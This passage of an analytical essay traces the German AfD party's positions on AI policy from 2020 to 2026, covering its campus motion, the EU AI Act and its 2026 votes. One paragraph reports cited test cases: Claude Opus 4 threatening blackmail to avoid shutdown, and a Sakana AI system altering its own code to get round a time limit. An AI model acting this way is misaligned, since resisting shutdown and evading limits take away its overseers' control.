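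The motion had seven demands. It called on the government to found the campus as quickly as possible and tie its funding to gross domestic product, but named no percentage. The south or south-west seemed the best location to the AfD because AI was furthest advanced there. The campus would get a significant share of the 100 new AI professorships the government had promised, with attractive pay. The AfD also wanted departments of medicine, energy and the humanities, and research on how AI changes society and work. The campus would coordinate all current AI research and develop applications for the *Mittelstand*.

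Little of this conflicts with the majority's recommendations on research funding and central steering. All the other groups still voted against the motion in the education committee and three others. The CDU/CSU pointed out that five AI centres already existed and wanted to develop them at European level. The SPD said the commission had already recommended linking up research. The Left preferred decentralised funding and accused the AfD of completely ignoring a European approach. The Greens also wanted strong European cooperation as the basis. The FDP's recorded remarks were about the commission's report, in which it had found the word "risk" twice as often as "opportunity".

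The European objection is accurate, because none of the seven demands involves another country. This omission is odd for a group whose speaker had complained two weeks earlier that Europe lacked its own networks and hardware. The Greens also thought that recruiting the best researchers depended on salaries, flexible administration and cooperation with business, and that Canada's Vector Institute had far more freedom in these areas than German institutions. The AfD's demand for attractive pay partly addresses this, but a new campus under the old rules would have had the same difficulty recruiting.

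### Discrimination, surveillance and one disputed dissent

At the same committee meeting, the AfD said it had concluded from the commission's work that Germany needed much greater national efforts to avoid falling further behind China and the United States. It considered "ideologically motivated" discussions, for example about non-discriminatory algorithms or sustainability, no basis for a self-determined AI policy.

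This departed from the majority, which wanted the state to use only non-discriminatory systems, and was sharper than anything Jongen had said in the plenary, where he had endorsed the consensus on human-centred AI. On sustainability, the AfD had sounded different in September, when Cotar, Schulz and Espendiller (2020) argued in *Digitaler Staat für mehr Nachhaltigkeit* that AI in public administration could greatly benefit the environment. The two positions are compatible if the AfD wanted to use AI for environmental purposes but did not want to judge AI systems by their environmental effects.

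The SPD rejected the charge of ideology, saying that all the other members of the commission had discussed discrimination and bias intensively to prevent surveillance on the Chinese model. That is not quite convincing, because bias and surveillance are different problems. A state could monitor everyone with a system that treats all groups equally.

The AfD was worried about surveillance. It cited Songdo, a South Korean "smart city" where, it said, all residents and workers are subject to permanent data collection to save energy and resources. It wanted neither Chinese nor American surveillance in Germany, and it called for vigilance and even resistance because most of the Bundestag had supported the pandemic laws.

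The SPD then said that an AfD dissent had claimed that asylum seekers with a university degree had a lower IQ than German pupils at a *Realschule*, an intermediate secondary school. The SPD called this intolerable. If the SPD's description is right, the dissent went far beyond the AfD's speeches in the plenary, and Felser's term for the dissents, "additional opinions", was very mild. But the description is a single sentence from an opponent, and it does not include the chapter the dissent opposed or any evidence the dissent offered for the claim. The committee's report contains no reply from the AfD. Jongen was one of the six members who signed the report, so he could have contested the record, but his signature does not mean that he accepted the SPD's account.

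### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorts AI systems into risk classes, an idea the study commission had failed to agree on. In July 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text, the AfD asked the Bundestag to commit the German government to 18 positions the party had put forward in an earlier motion.

Felser was the only one of the AfD's seven former commission members to sign the 2023 motion. Cotar still sat on the Bundestag's digital committee that November but no longer belonged to any parliamentary group, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). None of the seven signed the AfD's question of 2025 or its two general AI motions of 2026. These later texts are evidence of how the party's views developed, but not proof of what a dissent of 2020 meant.

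The motion *Umsetzung deutscher Positionen im Rahmen der Trilog-Verhandlungen zur Verabschiedung eines europäischen Gesetzes* (Lenk, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) turned Jongen's warnings into specific rules. The AfD wanted a general ban on real-time biometric identification for surveillance and a ban on social scoring by companies as well as states. It also wanted an international ban on weapons that make life-and-death decisions on their own, which the study commission had also wanted.

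The AfD accepted risk classes but wanted to keep the cost of complying with them low. Companies would first have to classify their own systems, and the AfD feared that only the global technology corporations could afford this. It asked for simpler and faster checks for start-ups. It also wanted regulators to consider the specific use of a high-risk system, a position close to that of the commission's majority. As evidence of German companies' weakness, it put the combined 2021 revenue of the eight largest German AI firms at about €170 million, less than 0.05 percent of world revenue.

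Two of the demands fit less well with the rest. The AfD wanted to keep AI legal for checking travel documents and protecting borders. Checking a passport is not mass surveillance, but "border protection" is undefined in the motion and could cover a great deal. The AfD also wanted to limit member states' freedom to add stricter rules, for example to protect employees. This would have spared companies from having to follow different rules in each country, but it is a surprising request from a party that wanted more national control over technology.

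In the digital committee in November 2023, Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked whether Germany planned an AI safety institute like those announced in Britain and the United States. Daniela Kluckert, by then a junior minister, said no. Benkstein also asked about shortening the AI Act's transition period and making the law friendlier to business. The AfD had proposed a transition of at most one year, during which the EU would consult companies, scientists and citizens and could still change the law. The AfD abstained on a CDU/CSU motion about the AI Act. Benkstein saw many parallels between the motion and her group's views, including opposition to more bureaucracy in Brussels, but found many of its demands too abstract.

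Naujok, Benkstein and colleagues put the same points to the government in writing that December, in *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*. Its 20 questions about the British summit on AI safety also included one about the carbon emissions of the German delegation's journey and one about whether the delegation was gender-neutral.

The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, and the AfD's members abstained. One of them, Christine Anderson (2024), explained why in an open letter titled *AI*. She feared that governments would use AI for mass surveillance, a social credit system and censorship, and that over-regulation would make Europe fall further behind. Jongen and Felser had raised the same concerns in 2020. Anderson found some of the law's provisions sensible and others not, and said that the other parties had blocked her group's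 amendments.

Anderson also wrote that regulation was undoubtedly necessary, and that rejecting the law would have meant giving up regulation altogether, even of high-risk technology. On its own, this is a reason to vote for the law despite its flaws. Abstaining makes sense only if those flaws made the law about as bad as having no law, and she did not say which provisions did so.

### Autonomous AI and the votes of 2026

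In July 2025 the AfD raised the danger of AI systems evading human control, which neither Felser nor Jongen had mentioned in the plenary in 2020. *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung* (Jünger, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) contains 30 questions to the government and describes two cases. In tests by the American company Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4 had threatened to publish a fictional employee's private information to prevent its shutdown. According to the AfD, the model did this in 84% of scenarios. A system from the Japanese company Sakana AI had changed its own code during an experiment to get round a time limit.

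The AfD concluded that Germany needed to set up supervision of AI faster and give the authorities enough staff. It also wanted additional national guidelines on systems that can modify themselves, and permanent monitoring of how autonomous AI affects fundamental rights, involving independent ethics councils and civil society. These demands went further than the party's position in 2020, when Jongen worried about what the state might do with AI. They are also hard to reconcile with the AfD's 2023 motion, in which it sought to restrict national additions to the AI Act.

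The AfD also asked whether the government was considering a moratorium on AI that could modify itself, or a special licence for systems with human-like autonomy. It did not say that it wanted either.

The federal government (Bundesregierung 2025) mostly pointed to the AI Act. It planned no national rules for AI models, because the Act already covered them and the European Commission's AI Office supervised the general-purpose ones. It had spent about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary research into safe and ethical AI, in addition to €50 million a year for five university centres that also did such research. When the AfD asked how it classed systems that rewrite their own code, the government did not answer the question and referred to a draft law on the responsibilities of the supervisory authorities.

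Edgar Naujok, who had signed the AfD's question, commented on 26 November 2025 on President Trump's move to massively loosen American AI rules to strengthen the economy. In the rough English version in Ground News' *Germany Must Not Captivate Itself at Ai* (2025), he praised Trump for a courage to be free that Germans did not even dare to think of. His wish for fewer rules is in line with Jongen's call for less bureaucracy, but it is hard to reconcile with the stronger supervision that he and his colleagues had wanted four months earlier. His praise also contrasts with the AfD's position in 2020, when it presented the United States partly as a warning.

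The digital committee voted on two other groups' AI motions on 10 June 2026. The Greens wanted the government to implement the AI Act faster and give the supervisory authority enough posts and money, much as the AfD had in 2025. They also wanted to rule out biometric identification in public places, whether in real time or afterwards. The AfD voted against the motion, as did the CDU/CSU and the SPD. The Bundestag's *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (2026) reports that the AfD called the motion a small piece of mislabelling, meant to create even more advisory boards from civil society.

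The AfD's stated reason for rejecting the motion is more telling than its vote, because a group has to accept or reject a motion as a whole. In its 2025 question, the AfD had called for civil society to help monitor AI. Within a year, it cited such participation as its reason for voting no. Robin Jünger was the first signatory of the question and the AfD's rapporteur on the motion.

The second motion came from the Left, which warned of racist and sexist bias in AI and wanted the government to resist any loosening of the AI Act. The AfD replied that this would slow competition, innovation and efficiency, according to the Bundestag's *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026). This is consistent with its impatience with the subject in 2020. The SPD also voted no, but because it thought the government's own bill to implement the AI Act already met the motion's main aims.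 The Bundestag planned to pass that bill the next evening and to make the Federal Network Agency the central authority, according to Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026).

### From a German campus to an "AI Airbus"

The AfD's industrial policy also changed. *Technologische Souveränität durch deutsches Fachwissen sichern* (Jünger, Höchst and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a European AI project modelled on Airbus, in which European countries would jointly develop language models, data infrastructure and computing capacity under German leadership. Five of the signatories, including Nicole Höchst, had also signed the 2020 campus motion. The new proposal largely meets the objection that the Left and the Greens raised then, although other countries might not accept a plan that reserves AI for Germany and assigns space travel to France.

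The AfD also wanted public authorities to prefer European digital products and the state to stop non-European investors from buying companies in key technologies. It wanted Germany to raise spending on research and development from 3.1% of gross domestic product in 2023 to 4% by 2028. These demands are more specific than Felser's call for European hardware and software, and closer to the commission majority's European approach than the campus was.

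Three months later, *Deutschland in die KI-Zukunft bringen* (Jünger, Rupp and colleagues, 2026) took a much harder line on the EU. It called for cutting the EU's bureaucracy by at least 80%, or else replacing the EU with a new organisation that would guarantee Germany access to the single market. The "AI Airbus", by contrast, was to operate exclusively under European standards and legal supervision. The AfD did not explain how Germany could lead such a project while threatening to replace the EU. The Bundestag debated both motions under one agenda item on 12 June (*Stenografischer Bericht, 84. Sitzung*, 2026).

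Parts of the June motion resembled the AfD's positions from 2020. The AfD again warned that Germany was becoming a "digital colony", a phrase Felser had used for Europe, and complained that the national AI strategy was full of worry about "allegedly" discriminating algorithms. It wanted binding ethical rules under which a human always makes the final decision, which is close to the majority's human-centred AI. The energy policy was new compared with the campus motion. Because AI needs a lot of electricity, the AfD wanted to bring back nuclear power, keep burning coal and lift sanctions on Russia.

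The AfD's emphasis on surveillance had shifted since 2020, when it cited smart cities as a step towards total control. Now it complained that foreign competitors were decades ahead in urban planning and in security and public order, and asked for a national strategy that included "intelligent" urban development and modern security systems. It proposed no specific safeguards against the permanent data collection that had alarmed it in Songdo. On 1 July 2026, *Deutschlands Grenzen wirksam sichern* (Lensing, Curio and colleagues, 2026) called for AI at Germany's borders, a use the AfD had already wanted to protect in the AI Act negotiations.
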